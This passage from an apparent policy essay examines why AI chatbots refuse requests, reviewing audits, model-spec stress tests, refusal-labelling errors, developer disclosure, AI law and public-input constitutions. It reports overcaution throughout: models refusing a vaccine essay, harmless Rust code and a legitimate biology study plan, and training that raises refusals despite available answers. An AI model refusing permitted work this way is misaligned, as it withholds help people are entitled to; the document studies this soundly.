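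A company might also train its model to refuse requests about elections, hate speech, defamation or explicit material because it fears legal trouble. The Future of Free Speech's *That Violates My Policies* examines laws and policies on AI-generated content in these areas across six jurisdictions.

Training data could also produce the pattern without any decision by a designer. Tang describes a separate study, published in *Nature* in May 2026, in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. It answered in English that China isn't generally considered one, and in Chinese that this depends on the definition of democracy. The company and its designers were the same in both cases, so the difference more likely comes from the text available in each language, some of which governments have shaped. The researchers found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence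 chatbots.

*It's the humans, not the data* (Bladon, 2026) instead traces geopolitical bias to post-training, the stage at which developers teach a model how to behave, and finds that the language of the prompt strengthens the bias. Both explanations may be partly right. A model could learn from its data that criticism of the Thai king is dangerous, then learn in post-training to refuse dangerous requests. Post-training includes written rules, human ratings and AI feedback, so even if it is the main cause, we still don't know whose judgment mattered.

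### Political opinions and even-handedness

The models' refusals to give opinions are easier to connect to their developers' stated aims. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash usually avoided a yes-or-no answer, while Grok 4 Fast, Llama 4 Maverick and the two DeepSeek models almost always gave one. Most models behaved much the same whether the question concerned a restrictive or a permissive place. The Board infers that developers probably chose these policies. Anthropic says it trains Claude to be politically even-handed, and xAI says it wants to maximise users' control.

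This is some of the best evidence in the audit that designers' choices affect refusals, but the choices needn't be moral ones. A company that sells to people of all parties has a commercial reason to keep its model out of politics, and it may have a legal one too. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about companies that secretly train models to produce "ideologically motivated distortions". Calvert considers the Commission's premise speculative. The proposal came after the Board's tests, so it can't have caused these results, but it shows the kind of pressure companies face.

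The Board's scoring also affects the comparison. The Board counted a reply as a refusal if it gave roughly equal reasons for yes and no without choosing between them. That definition makes sense for a question that demands a yes or no, but Anthropic might regard the same reply as what an even-handed model should write. Claude's high refusal rate on opinions therefore partly measures how often it gives balanced answers.

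Even-handedness is also separate from willingness to help. When asked for flyers and limericks, GPT-5.2 refused about a quarter of requests about permissive places and nearly the same share of those about restrictive ones, while Grok 4 Fast refused none. Both would pass a test that measured only equal treatment. Grok was less even-handed with violent material, refusing 89% of requests about restrictive places and 61% of those about permissive ones.

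### Models from different countries

In a larger comparison, *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models, in up to six languages, to describe 3,991 politically relevant figures. They used ordinary requests, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, they showed the same model its own description and asked it to rate, on a five-point scale, how positively the writer seemed to view the person.

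American models answering in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably than Chinese models answering in Chinese did. The Chinese models described many Soviet, Russian, North Korean and Chinese leaders more favourably. Both language and country of origin made a difference, so the researchers conclude that design choices matter as well as differences between the texts available in each language.

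The comparison among American companies supports the paper's title less clearly. Google's Gemini was the most favourable to figures associated with progressive causes, and xAI's Grok was the least. But the Anthropic and OpenAI models were closer to Grok, while Meta's were closer to Gemini. Given Elon Musk's stated aims for Grok, we might have expected a wider gap between it and its main competitors. The Grok version tested was also an early one, so we can't learn much from the result about the instructions that xAI's tutors later received.

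The Chinese models also differed from one another, although their makers operate under the same national laws. Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable to figures associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, while Baidu's model was more favourable to those associated with central planning. The researchers suggest that Baidu was building for the Chinese market and Alibaba for an international one. If so, the difference may reflect the companies' customers more than their engineers' beliefs.

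Buyl and colleagues measured descriptions rather than refusals, and they didn't try to identify the causes. A model might describe a dissident warmly and still decline to write a leaflet for her campaign. Llama 4 Maverick similarly advised against supporting the Chinese authorities but wouldn't write a flyer against Xi. Each model also rated its own descriptions, so some differences may come from how the models rate tone.

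### Five models, one set of rules

If refusals reflected designers' intentions closely, models trained on the same written rules should refuse the same requests. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, tested this with requests that force a choice between two reasonable values. One asked for an exciting story about two 14-year-olds who shoplift, with no moral lesson. The method had four steps:

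1. The researchers drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of more than 3,000 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations.
2. AI models wrote requests that set the two values against each other, including versions in which the user clearly favours one side. This produced more than 410,000 requests.
3. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered them.
4. Claude Opus 4 wrote a scale for each value, from 0 for replies that strongly oppose it to 6 for replies that strongly favour it. The researchers then used the scales to score every reply.

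They measured disagreement about a request as

disagreement = the larger of SD(scores for value 1) and SD(scores for value 2)

where SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. If six models score 5 on a value and six score 2, the standard deviation is 1.5, which was the threshold for high disagreement. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

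Five of the twelve models came from OpenAI, which trains its models to follow its Model Spec. The researchers had three AI judges compare these models' replies with the Spec. The judges' majority verdict was that all five replies broke or might have broken the Spec for 1.1% of requests in a random sample and 5.1% of requests that divided the OpenAI models.

In some of these cases, the rules conflict. When a request could serve research or cause harm, answering may break a safety rule, and refusing may break the rule to assume good intentions. The judges also interpreted the Spec differently. Any two agreed on 68% to 77% of replies, so some apparent violations are disputes about what the text means.

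A refusal can go against the written rules. All five OpenAI models declined to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues think these refusals conflict with the Spec's instruction to present views from any point on the spectrum of opinion. They note that in one of the Spec's examples, the model writes a tobacco company's business plan without raising moral concerns. OpenAI could reply that the essay would have to misstate facts. But someone who saw only the refusals might wrongly conclude that the Spec plainly forbids such essays.

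The companies' models did differ in how they refused. Claude models more often softened a refusal with an explanation, while OpenAI's o3 refused outright more often than any other model. This difference in behaviour policy could reflect a view about how to treat users. Other differences look accidental and unrelated to moral views. Some larger models refused to write code using "unsafe" types, a normal feature of the programming language Rust, while smaller ones correctly treated the request as harmless.

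Researchers' own values can also affect how they interpret refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fully complied with fewer than 10% of the requests that divided the models. Zhang and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, write that this matches their intuition that it is "perhaps the most morally aligned" Claude model. Their reading treats reluctance to comply as a sign of good morals. Anthropic's later constitution suggests a different standard, since it warns that excessive caution has real downsides.

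### When an answer is counted as a refusal

All of these comparisons depend on recognising refusals correctly. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) show in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* that refusal counts can be far off. They gave 26 models 864 survey questions about life and values in 16 Middle Eastern and North African countries. A small AI judge and a search for set phrases together labelled 218,901 replies as refusals.

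Three people then checked a random sample of 500 "refusals" and found that 27% contained a real answer. Some models had said they lacked data and then given a number anyway, and others had declined to offer a personal opinion but supplied an "illustrative" one. The researchers also wrote an automatic check, and people agreed with 89% of the mistakes it flagged in the sample. It flagged 36.5% of the refusals in the full set as probably not genuine.

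The exact share is uncertain, because the automatic check flagged only 27.6% of the random sample of 500, and a gap that large between the sample and the full set is unlikely to be due to chance. Even at the lower figure, more than a quarter of the refusals were mislabelled.

The errors were concentrated in two models, so they could distort comparisons between developers. FANAR-1.9B, a small Arabic-focused model, seemed to refuse sensitive questions more often than harmless ones by 20.5 percentage points, but the gap was 1.9 points after correction. For Aya-Expanse-8B, it fell from 27.3 to 11.6 points. An auditor using the original labels might have concluded that FANAR's designers were unusually cautious about subjects such as homosexuality and religious tolerance, when the model had mostly given long, hedged answers that the judge mislabeled as refusals.

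The average gap across all 26 models fell only from 7.3 to 6.2 points, so the general finding still holds. The Oversight Board's labels seem more reliable. Its reviewers checked 390 replies that they hadn't used to develop the classifiers, and the classifiers matched their verdicts 97% of the time.

### Cases in which the training or the rules changed

Comparing versions of the same model rules out many of the rival explanations. Zahraei and colleagues tested OLMo-3-32B, an open model whose developers released copies from several stages of training. The model refused 9% of the sensitive questions after learning to imitate sample conversations, 19% after training on preferences between replies, and 36% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The accuracy of the answers it did give, measured against the surveys, rose at the preference stage and then stayed about the same.

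Not knowing the answer doesn't fully explain why the models refused. When a model refused, the researchers looked at the probability it had assigned to each possible answer at the start of its reply. Across the models, the answers inferred from these probabilities on sensitive questions were slightly closer to the survey results than the answers models gave freely (0.718 against 0.690, where 1 is a perfect match). In a separate experiment, adjusting an internal signal associated with refusal moved the refusal rate from 0% to 100%.

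This is good evidence that later training can make a model refuse more even when it has an answer available. The largest rise came in a stage that rewards answers a computer can check, such as solutions to maths problems, so the extra refusals may have been a side effect and aren't evidence that anyone wanted OLMo to refuse these questions.

The developer's decision is clearer in the case of Anthropic, which put a filter focused on biological risks, called a constitutional classifier, on Claude Opus 4 but not on Claude Sonnet 4. Zhang and colleagues found that Opus 4 flatly refused biology requests much more often than requests on other subjects. It even blocked a request they considered legitimate, for a study plan in synthetic biology. They attribute most of the systematic differences between the two models to the filter. The models differed in other ways too, but a gap concentrated in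 the subject the filter targets is much stronger evidence that a developer's decision affected refusals than an overall difference between two companies' models.

The decision probably reflects a judgment that it is better to wrongly refuse some students than to risk helping someone make a biological weapon. That judgment is partly moral, but the company would also suffer enormous damage if its model contributed to an attack, so it has both moral and self-interested reasons to use the filter.

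Questions from Reuters led Meta to drop rules that allowed its chatbots to engage in romantic roleplay with children, and the company then updated the chatbots to block some conversations with teenagers. The staff who had approved those rules probably did not all change their moral views at that moment, so fear of scandal better explains the timing.

The reported unapproved changes to Grok's instructions at xAI affected what it said, not what it refused. The accounts of these episodes at Meta and xAI also don't give refusal rates for the same requests just before and after the change, so we can say that the companies changed their rules or instructions but not how much refusals changed.

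### Separating moral views from company interests

Researchers can learn most from cases in which the explanations make different predictions. For refusals to write protest flyers, they could look for these patterns:

| Possible cause | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Designers' moral views | Similar refusals in every market, and a change when different people take over the rules |
| National law | Refusals that depend on where the user or company is, and a change when the law changes |
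| Liability or reputation | More refusals after a lawsuit or scandal, and fewer when a business customer accepts the risk |
| Customers' preferences | Different refusals in products for different buyers |
| Training data | A similar pattern before the model learns to refuse, and differences between languages |

None of these tests would be conclusive alone. A designer may believe that obeying the law is a moral duty, or that adults in different countries face different risks. New managers often bring a new business strategy as well as new values. A company may also hire people whose views already suit its interests, in which case both explanations would be true.

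Records from the time of a decision would be better evidence of the designers' motives than a later public statement, because a company has an incentive to describe a commercial choice as an ethical one. The most useful records would show what each person recommended, their reasons and the alternatives they rejected. Suppose a team is deciding whether its model should give a dose range for MDMA. The lawyers see no serious risk, customers want the answer, and refusing would lose the company business. If the designers still choose refusal because they think it is wrong to make drug use easier, their moral view has changed what the model refuses. If the lawyers had instead advised refusal and the designers had followed that advice despite wanting the model to answer, users would see the same refusal, but it would not reflect the designers' moral view.

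## What do developers disclose, and what would be worth disclosing?

Developers don't usually publish records of who recommended a refusal rule, or why. Since 2022 the leading companies have published more about how they want their models to behave and less about the people who rate the answers.

### Ten questions about six model families

*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) searched the public documents on six model families from five companies for answers to ten questions. Five questions cover the objectives a company sets for its models, who chose them, which objective takes priority when two conflict, how the company designed the rating task, and how it selected and prepared annotators. The other five are about the data: where the prompts came from, whether the company filtered the ratings, how many it collected, how it used them, and whether it published them.

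The table gives the answers to the three questions that matter most for refusals.

| Models | Who chose the objectives? | Which objective wins a conflict? | Who were the annotators? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI) | The researchers in 2022, later the company | An answer for 2022 only | Details for 2022 only |
| Claude (Anthropic) | The researchers, who wrote that researchers alone shouldn't decide | No ranking, but researchers adjusted the balance afterwards | Details for 2022, then general statements about contractors |
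| Gemini (Google) | Names internal review teams, but not as the ones who chose | "A particular focus on safety", with no method | Says only that some projects considered diversity |
| Llama (Meta) | No information | Harmlessness, for some Llama 2 training data | Describes screening tests, but not the people |
| Gemma (Google) | No information | No information | No information |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | No information | No information | No information |

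All six families share the broad aims of making models helpful, harmless and truthful. These aims go back to a 2021 paper by researchers at Anthropic, whom Chalkidis calls an "undeclared authority" over the field. But people who agree that a model should be harmless can still disagree about whether it should tell a user what dose of MDMA to take.

Chalkidis graded each answer from 0 (no information) to 4 (complete). Developers disclosed high-quality information only for early models in the GPT, Claude and Llama families, and disclosure then declined sharply or stopped. Anthropic was the only company to release its preference data, about 160,000 comparisons. Buyl and colleagues later used part of that dataset to measure how annotators used their discretion, which outsiders can't do for the other five families.

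Trade secrecy may explain some of the decline. Chalkidis also suggests that companies now focus on reasoning and other new abilities, have little new to report about human feedback, and rely more on ratings from AI models. If AI models now do most of the rating, a table of human annotators would describe only a small part of the process. Readers would need to know which model did the rating and what instructions it had.

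The audit is only one person's working paper, and its list of OpenAI documents leaves out the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) describes a "chain of command" for handling some conflicts, which puts OpenAI's instructions first, then those of the business using the model, then the user's. Because this ranks instructions by who gives them, it doesn't settle a conflict between two of OpenAI's own rules at the same level.

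Chalkidis also misreads some demographic figures. The audit puts 53% of the InstructGPT annotators in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States, but the 53% refers to ethnicity and the 17% to nationality, and both cover only the 19 people who answered a survey. The audit's summary describes the vast majority of annotators as under 35, which was true of fewer than half of Anthropic's select workers. Since a specialist misread these tables, a useful disclosure should state exactly what the company asked and how many people answered.

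### Newer system cards and the Transparency Index

A system card is a developer's public report on a new model, mostly about its abilities and risks. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, lists "data-labeling services and paid contractors" among the sources of training data. OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini mentions information from "human trainers and researchers", according to the *OpenAI Transparency Report* by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. Readers can't learn from either phrase how many people rated answers, where they live or what they were taught about when a model should refuse.

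That assessment is part of a yearly comparison of developers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, with one point for each adequate disclosure. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Part of the drop comes from a different set of companies and a harder test, in which only nine indicators stayed the same. But the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

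Some companies also stopped publishing things they had published before. For Llama 2, Meta listed the kinds of content it wanted to restrict, including criminal activity, self-harm and unqualified medical or legal advice. Wan and colleagues found no similar list for Llama 4.

The scores confirm that companies disclose more about the rules for their models than about the people who help train them. On average, companies earned 67% of the points for disclosing how a model should behave and 31% for disclosing how they acquired training data, a category that includes human ratings. Anthropic earned 100% and 25%, and OpenAI earned 75% and 8%.

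Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives Anthropic zero on all three indicators about data made by people, which cover its main suppliers, the instructions it gives them, and the workers' pay, location and protections. Anthropic described the protections but not the pay. It had published some instructions for annotators in 2022, but the assessors gave no credit for them because outsiders could not tell whether they were still in use.

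A company could score 100 and still leave out much of what matters for refusals. The indicator on workers covers which countries at least a quarter of them live in, but no indicator covers their age, religion, politics or moral views, or how the company combines their ratings. Another indicator requires a chart of how the company organises the staff who build and release the model. Only AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer provided one, and such a chart needn't identify who decides what the model refuses.

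### Reporting in research datasets

Commercial secrecy can't be the only reason for these gaps, because academic researchers leave out much of the same information. In *Web(er) of Hate*, Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) reviewed 135 datasets of hate speech and other abusive language. For 78 of them (58%), the creators reported nothing about the annotators' demographics.

The datasets that described their annotators mostly reported traits that are easy to record. Age and gender were each reported for 33 datasets, education for 18 and sexual orientation for six. Only three datasets, about 2%, reported annotators' political leanings, although politics probably affects what many people regard as hateful.

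Other decisions that shape the labels were also poorly documented. Twenty-three datasets came with no definition of hate speech, and about half came with no clear account of how label quality was checked. At least 48 datasets used a simple majority vote to settle disagreements. Nine left out the disputed examples, so a classifier trained on one of them would not learn from the cases that people found hardest.

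Wang and colleagues argue that no definition of hate speech can be complete or neutral, so researchers should write down the value judgments behind their own definitions. This would help with refusals too, because a table of annotators' ages can't show whether researchers told annotators to treat every slur as hateful, regardless of who used it and why.

### What a published rulebook leaves out

When a developer publishes its specification or constitution, outsiders can check whether the model follows it, as Zhang and colleagues did with OpenAI's refusals to write an essay against vaccines. Without a published rule, outsiders could not have argued that those refusals were a mistake rather than a policy.

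These documents reveal much less about how the company made its decisions. They leave out the more detailed internal guidelines, and the Model Spec doesn't record who objected to a rule or which alternatives the company rejected.

Before releasing the February 2025 edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI consulted the public through pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed proposed rules and its models' behaviour. It said the results had "directly informed some modifications", but the announcement didn't identify them, so a reader can't tell whether the participants changed a rule about refusals or a sentence about tone. OpenAI also said it would stop writing a post for every update and would keep successive versions in a public repository, where readers can compare the wording but will seldom find the reasons for a change.

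Anthropic has been more open about authorship, which has made some specific criticism possible. In *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, published by the Integrity Institute, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues examined the outside commenters Anthropic thanks. They found no women, no human rights expert, and nobody they could identify as bringing a perspective from Africa, Asia or South America. They also quote a reviewer, David Jay, who called the constitution "a document about values, but not about governance". The constitution describes what Claude should care about, but not how people can contest or revise those values, or who is accountable for a bad decision.

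Jay's point is the stronger of the two, because the constitution's list of names doesn't show how anyone's comments affected the text. The evidence about the commenters' backgrounds is also rough. Wimmer and colleagues relied on public profiles and couldn't identify two of the commenters. They counted 17 people, while Willison counted 15.

Wimmer and colleagues want Anthropic to define terms such as "harm" and "ethical" using the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. That would give outsiders a familiar standard. But Anthropic's earlier constitution already drew on the Declaration, and the AI models that He and colleagues tested still disagreed widely about an equality rule adapted from it.

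### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring developers to disclose useful information about refusals, but mostly to regulators. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, with penalties from August 2026. Developers must publish a summary of their training data, but Wan and colleagues note that the Act otherwise requires little public disclosure.

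Developers must also keep technical documentation that regulators can request. Under Annex XI of the Act, this covers how they obtained and selected their data, what they designed the model to optimise for, and their key design choices, with the "rationale and assumptions" behind them. On that basis, a regulator could reasonably ask why a company trained its model to refuse questions about drug doses. But the annex doesn't specifically require developers to give the number or backgrounds of their annotators, or the names of the staff who made the choices. A voluntary code that helps companies comply with the Act encourages them to consider publishing their documentation.

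The main US state laws on AI address severe risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires developers to publish frameworks and to report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A company could meet these requirements without revealing anything about who rates its models' answers or who decides that a model should refuse a question about MDMA.

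Federal purchasing rules focus more on values. A July 2025 executive order directed agencies to buy language models only from developers that don't deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgments, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors could show openness about such judgments by disclosing system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives), specifications or evaluations. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to obtain documents such as an acceptable use policy and a model or system card. These documents would describe the rules and the model's behaviour, but not necessarily the annotators or the policy team.

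More disclosure to governments won't necessarily help the public. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly favour private disclosure. Regulators can act on private information, but researchers can't use it to test whether annotators' views affect refusals.

### Six things worth disclosing

The evidence on ratings, training and rules suggests six disclosures that would help outsiders explain a model's refusals.

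| Disclosure | What it would help to show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Dated instructions for annotators and AI graders | How much the rules leave to judgment | Rivals could copy them, and users could exploit them |
| Reasons and rejected options for disputed rules | Whether moral, legal or commercial arguments won | Staff may become less candid |
| Size, location, recruitment and screening of the annotator pool | Whom the company hired, and whom it turned away | Readers might identify individuals |
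| Annotators' own views on a fixed set of borderline requests | What they think a model should refuse | The company could choose convenient requests |
| Ratings per answer, rate of disagreement and method of aggregation | Whether minority views reach the training data | Companies can raise agreement artificially |
| Refusal rates on fixed requests before and after a rule change | Whether the change affected the model | The company could train on the test |

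Privacy is a serious concern in a pool of 40 people. If a company published a table dividing them by two genders, four age groups and five regions, it would have 40 cells, with an average of one person in each. Anyone who knew that a particular woman over 50 had worked on the project might find her in the table. If the company also published individual ratings, they could learn her views on drugs or sex.

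A company could avoid most of this by publishing one trait at a time and merging any group of fewer than five people with another. Leaving out the small group wouldn't work, because a reader could find its size by subtracting the other groups from the total of 40. But in a pool that size, merging would hide any group that makes up less than 12.5%.

If a company surveyed 40 contract annotators about a borderline request and all of them thought the model should refuse, publishing the total would reveal each person's answer, so the company could report "more than 90%" instead. An outside organisation should run the survey anonymously, because annotators might otherwise give the answers they think their employer wants. For disputed rules, the company could publish the arguments and the number of people on each side without naming anyone, although colleagues might still recognise who made an argument.

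Trade secrecy is a good reason to withhold some of this information, but not all of it. In its response to the Index, Anthropic said that information was proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google gave more specific reasons, for example that figures on computing power could help competitors work out how it builds its models. A competitor would probably gain less from knowing that five people rate each answer or that the company takes a majority vote.

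The instructions are more valuable, because a rival could use them to copy months of work. But OpenAI published its InstructGPT instructions in 2022 and has since placed the Model Spec in the public domain, so it evidently considers some of its rules safe to share. IBM earned every point for disclosing how it built its model, including its instructions for people who create data, and has stayed in business. Similar disclosure might still hurt OpenAI's business, because IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may demand more information than ordinary chatbot users do.

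Disclosure can also invite gaming by users and companies. A user who learns that a model refuses anyone who mentions an illegal purpose can leave the purpose out. But that rule is already public in the Model Spec, and knowing how annotators should rate a reply about MDMA wouldn't help anyone make a weapon. Companies could withhold the detailed rules on biological weapons and hacking, where knowing the exact boundary would help an attacker, and publish those on drugs, sex and politics, where people's values differ more.

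Companies can game disclosures to get a good score. Nearly all of IBM's answers to the Index followed the format of the sample answers. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those whose reports the researchers compiled, partly because they revealed new facts and partly, perhaps, because more open companies chose to take part. A company could likewise report high agreement among annotators because it hired like-minded people or asked annotators to predict other people's reactions instead of giving their own.

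An outside body should therefore choose the borderline requests, keep some secret and replace some each year. Otherwise a company could train its model on the requests used to measure refusals. None of the 13 companies in the Index adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so outsiders would have trouble detecting this.

Age, gender and ethnicity explain only about 5% of the differences in how strict raters are. A demographic table can still reveal an obvious gap, such as a pool with nobody over 50, but readers could easily mistake it for a guide to the annotators' moral views. If a company published only one table about its annotators, a table of their views on borderline requests would be more useful than a demographic one.

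Suppose 34 of a company's 40 annotators think a model should give a safe dose range for MDMA, but the model refuses nine times out of ten. The annotators' moral views would then be an unlikely explanation, and outsiders could look at the instructions the annotators were given. If these required the lowest score for any reply with a dose, the people who wrote the rules would be the more likely source. If the instructions didn't cover doses, the cause might be an AI grader, the mix of training examples or a filter. Refusal rates from before and after a change to any of these would help to show which was responsible.

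Outsiders would need the record of the decision to find out why the rule-writers chose the rule, but that record is the hardest of the six to publish. Staff who expect the public to read their objections may stop writing them down, and lawyers will want to keep their advice confidential. An independent auditor could read the original records in private and publish a short account of the options, the main reasons and whether anyone dissented. The public would then have to trust the auditor instead of relying on an explanation the company wrote after the fact.

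## Can refusal rules be made representative of the public?

A company could disclose everything about its annotators and rule-writers without giving the public any say in what its models refuse. Researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have each asked members of the public how a chatbot should behave or which answers they prefer. The researchers differed in whom they asked and what they did with the answers, partly because "representative" has several meanings.

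### Four meanings of "representative"

Suppose 60% of a country's adults want chatbots to refuse questions about a safe dose of MDMA. The other 40% want an answer, including nearly all of the 3% who take the drug. A company could represent the public in at least four ways:

- It could consult a panel that matches the population in age, gender, region and other traits. This settles who takes part, but not what the company does with their answers.
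- It could follow the majority, in which case the model refuses.
- It could give more weight to the people the rule affects most. Drug users would then probably get their answer, unless the company decided that the parents of teenagers had more at stake.
- It could set different defaults for different people, so that the model answers in some countries, or for some adults, and refuses elsewhere.

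A panel of 1,000 people that perfectly mirrored the country would include 30 drug users, and the majority would outvote them. A panel can also match the population's demographics without matching its moral views, because age and gender predict little about how strictly people judge answers.

### What a sample of 1,000 people can show

Even a truly random sample gives only an estimate. The usual margin of error is

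margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where *p* is the share of people who hold a view and *n* is the number of people asked. If opinion is evenly split, a sample of 1,000 has a margin of about 3 percentage points, which is good enough for most purposes. For a subgroup of 50 people within that sample, the margin is about 14 points. If 60% of those 50 people wanted the model to refuse, the true figure for their group could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%, so the company couldn't be confident that most of the group wanted refusal.

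To reduce the subgroup's margin of error to 3 points, the company would need to survey about 1,000 people from the subgroup. If the subgroup makes up 5% of the population, that would take a random sample of 20,000. It would be cheaper to recruit extra people from the subgroup and give each of them less weight in the national total, but the company would have to decide in advance which groups matter. The formula also accounts only for chance, not for badly worded questions or the kind of people who volunteer for online studies.

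*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,500 people born in 75 countries and recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies. They held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and rated the answers. The British and American samples roughly matched census figures for age, ethnicity and gender, but the participants as a whole were disproportionately White, Western and educated, and all spoke English. More than 40% came from Britain or the United States (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, *PLURAL*, 2026). That leaves an average of roughly a dozen people from each of the other countries, far too few to estimate national opinion.

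Before their conversations, PRISM participants said how important various qualities were in a model. These stated priorities correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for preferring particular answers, though Kirk and colleagues caution that the design of the task may explain some of this. Still, a company that asks people for general rules may get different guidance from one that asks them to judge replies.

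### The answers people can choose from

A representative panel can choose only from the answers it sees. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and tested 21 models on the same everyday requests. The researchers calculate that the models' English answers, which leaned towards secular values and self-expression, matched the preferences of only 41% of people.

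When a model wrote sets of four answers in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included an answer that reflected traditional values. When the researchers asked for four answers that "represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%. The same lack of variety could affect refusals. If all four replies to the MDMA question decline, even a perfectly representative panel can only choose among refusals.

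The researchers used the second method to build a separate dataset, Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion splits on a single request. But the dataset covers general preferences and wasn't designed to measure what people want models to refuse.

Agarwal and colleagues' dataset, PLURAL, covers more countries by having AI models write the preferences. It draws on the Integrated Values Survey, which interviewed 156,658 people in 92 countries and territories between 2017 and 2022. The researchers took 100 respondents from each of 20 countries and gave a model each person's demographic traits and survey answers. The model wrote requests with two replies each, and labeled which reply the person would supposedly prefer and which they would reject. This produced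 about 500,000 examples.

The synthetic preferences preserved much of the difference between countries. A simple classifier identified which of five countries a respondent came from 89.4% of the time using the survey answers and 78.0% of the time using the synthetic preferences, compared with 20% by guessing. People in India, Brazil and Japan also judged that models trained on their country's examples gave replies more typical of its values than other models did.

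PLURAL is weaker evidence of what people want a chatbot to refuse. The survey was about people's own values, and someone who strongly disapproves of drugs might still want a chatbot to help a user avoid an overdose. Agarwal and colleagues also asked their evaluators which reply was more typical of the country, not which one they would choose.

### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project trained a model on rules that members of the public had proposed. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 US adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They couldn't balance the sample by race because the survey company's tools didn't track it.

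They also excluded people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The paper cites a 2023 survey in which 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, so the filter may have excluded a large part of the public. The process then had five steps:

1. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements about how an AI should behave, using an online tool called Polis. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with. After 30 votes, participants could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
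2. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and irrelevant ones, which left 275. They rejected "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because a constitution can't give a model the means to do so.
3. An algorithm sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted.
4. The researchers kept the statements with the most support across both groups, until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution at the time.
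5. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

The fourth step used a measure called group-aware consensus:

consensus = (share of group A who agree) × (share of group B who agree)

The cutoff was 0.723. Suppose group A contains 80% of the participants and group B contains the rest. If 95% of group A and 70% of group B support a statement, it has 90% support overall but scores 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665, so it fails. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74 and passes, although it is less popular overall. A majority therefore can't easily impose a rule that a large minority dislikes.

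The method protects only minorities that vote differently on many subjects. People who take drugs would probably be spread across both groups, so the formula would give their views no special protection. The researchers chose not to analyse the votes by demographic group because they were concerned about privacy and about claiming to speak for particular groups.

Group-aware consensus also favours statements that hardly anyone disputes. Even a rule that 80% of both groups support scores only 0.64 and fails. A statement that chatbots should give drug doses would probably fail, and so would one that they should refuse. The constitution would then not mention the subject, and the model would have to work out an answer from general principles such as being respectful and honest. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may agree on a principle but disagree about how to apply it, and that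 they left conflicts between principles for the model to resolve.

This also makes their finding of "relatively low polarization" less reassuring. Most participants agreed on most statements, but many of the statements were general. People who agree that an AI should be honest may still disagree about a borderline refusal.

### How the public's rules changed the model

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. It also more often described what a model should do, while Anthropic's concentrated on what a model should avoid.

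The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models did about equally well on maths and language tests, and people found them about equally helpful. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested.

The models also refused different things. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other declined to answer. When asked whether to legalise murder, the public's model argued against it, while the other was more likely to decline. But the public's model more often refused to answer survey questions about political opinions. These differences fit the public's emphasis on objectivity, because the moon landing, unlike political opinions, is a matter of evidence.

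As a result, the public's model was slightly worse at reproducing Americans' political opinions, scoring two to three percentage points lower for every group from very conservative to very liberal. People can hold strong opinions and still want a chatbot to keep out of politics, so a model that behaves as the public wants may represent the public's beliefs poorly.

The evidence about refusals is limited. Two of the researchers wrote prompts to bring out differences between the models, and the paper gives examples rather than refusal rates. The examples show that public input can change a model's refusals, but not by how much.

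### OpenAI's collective alignment exercise

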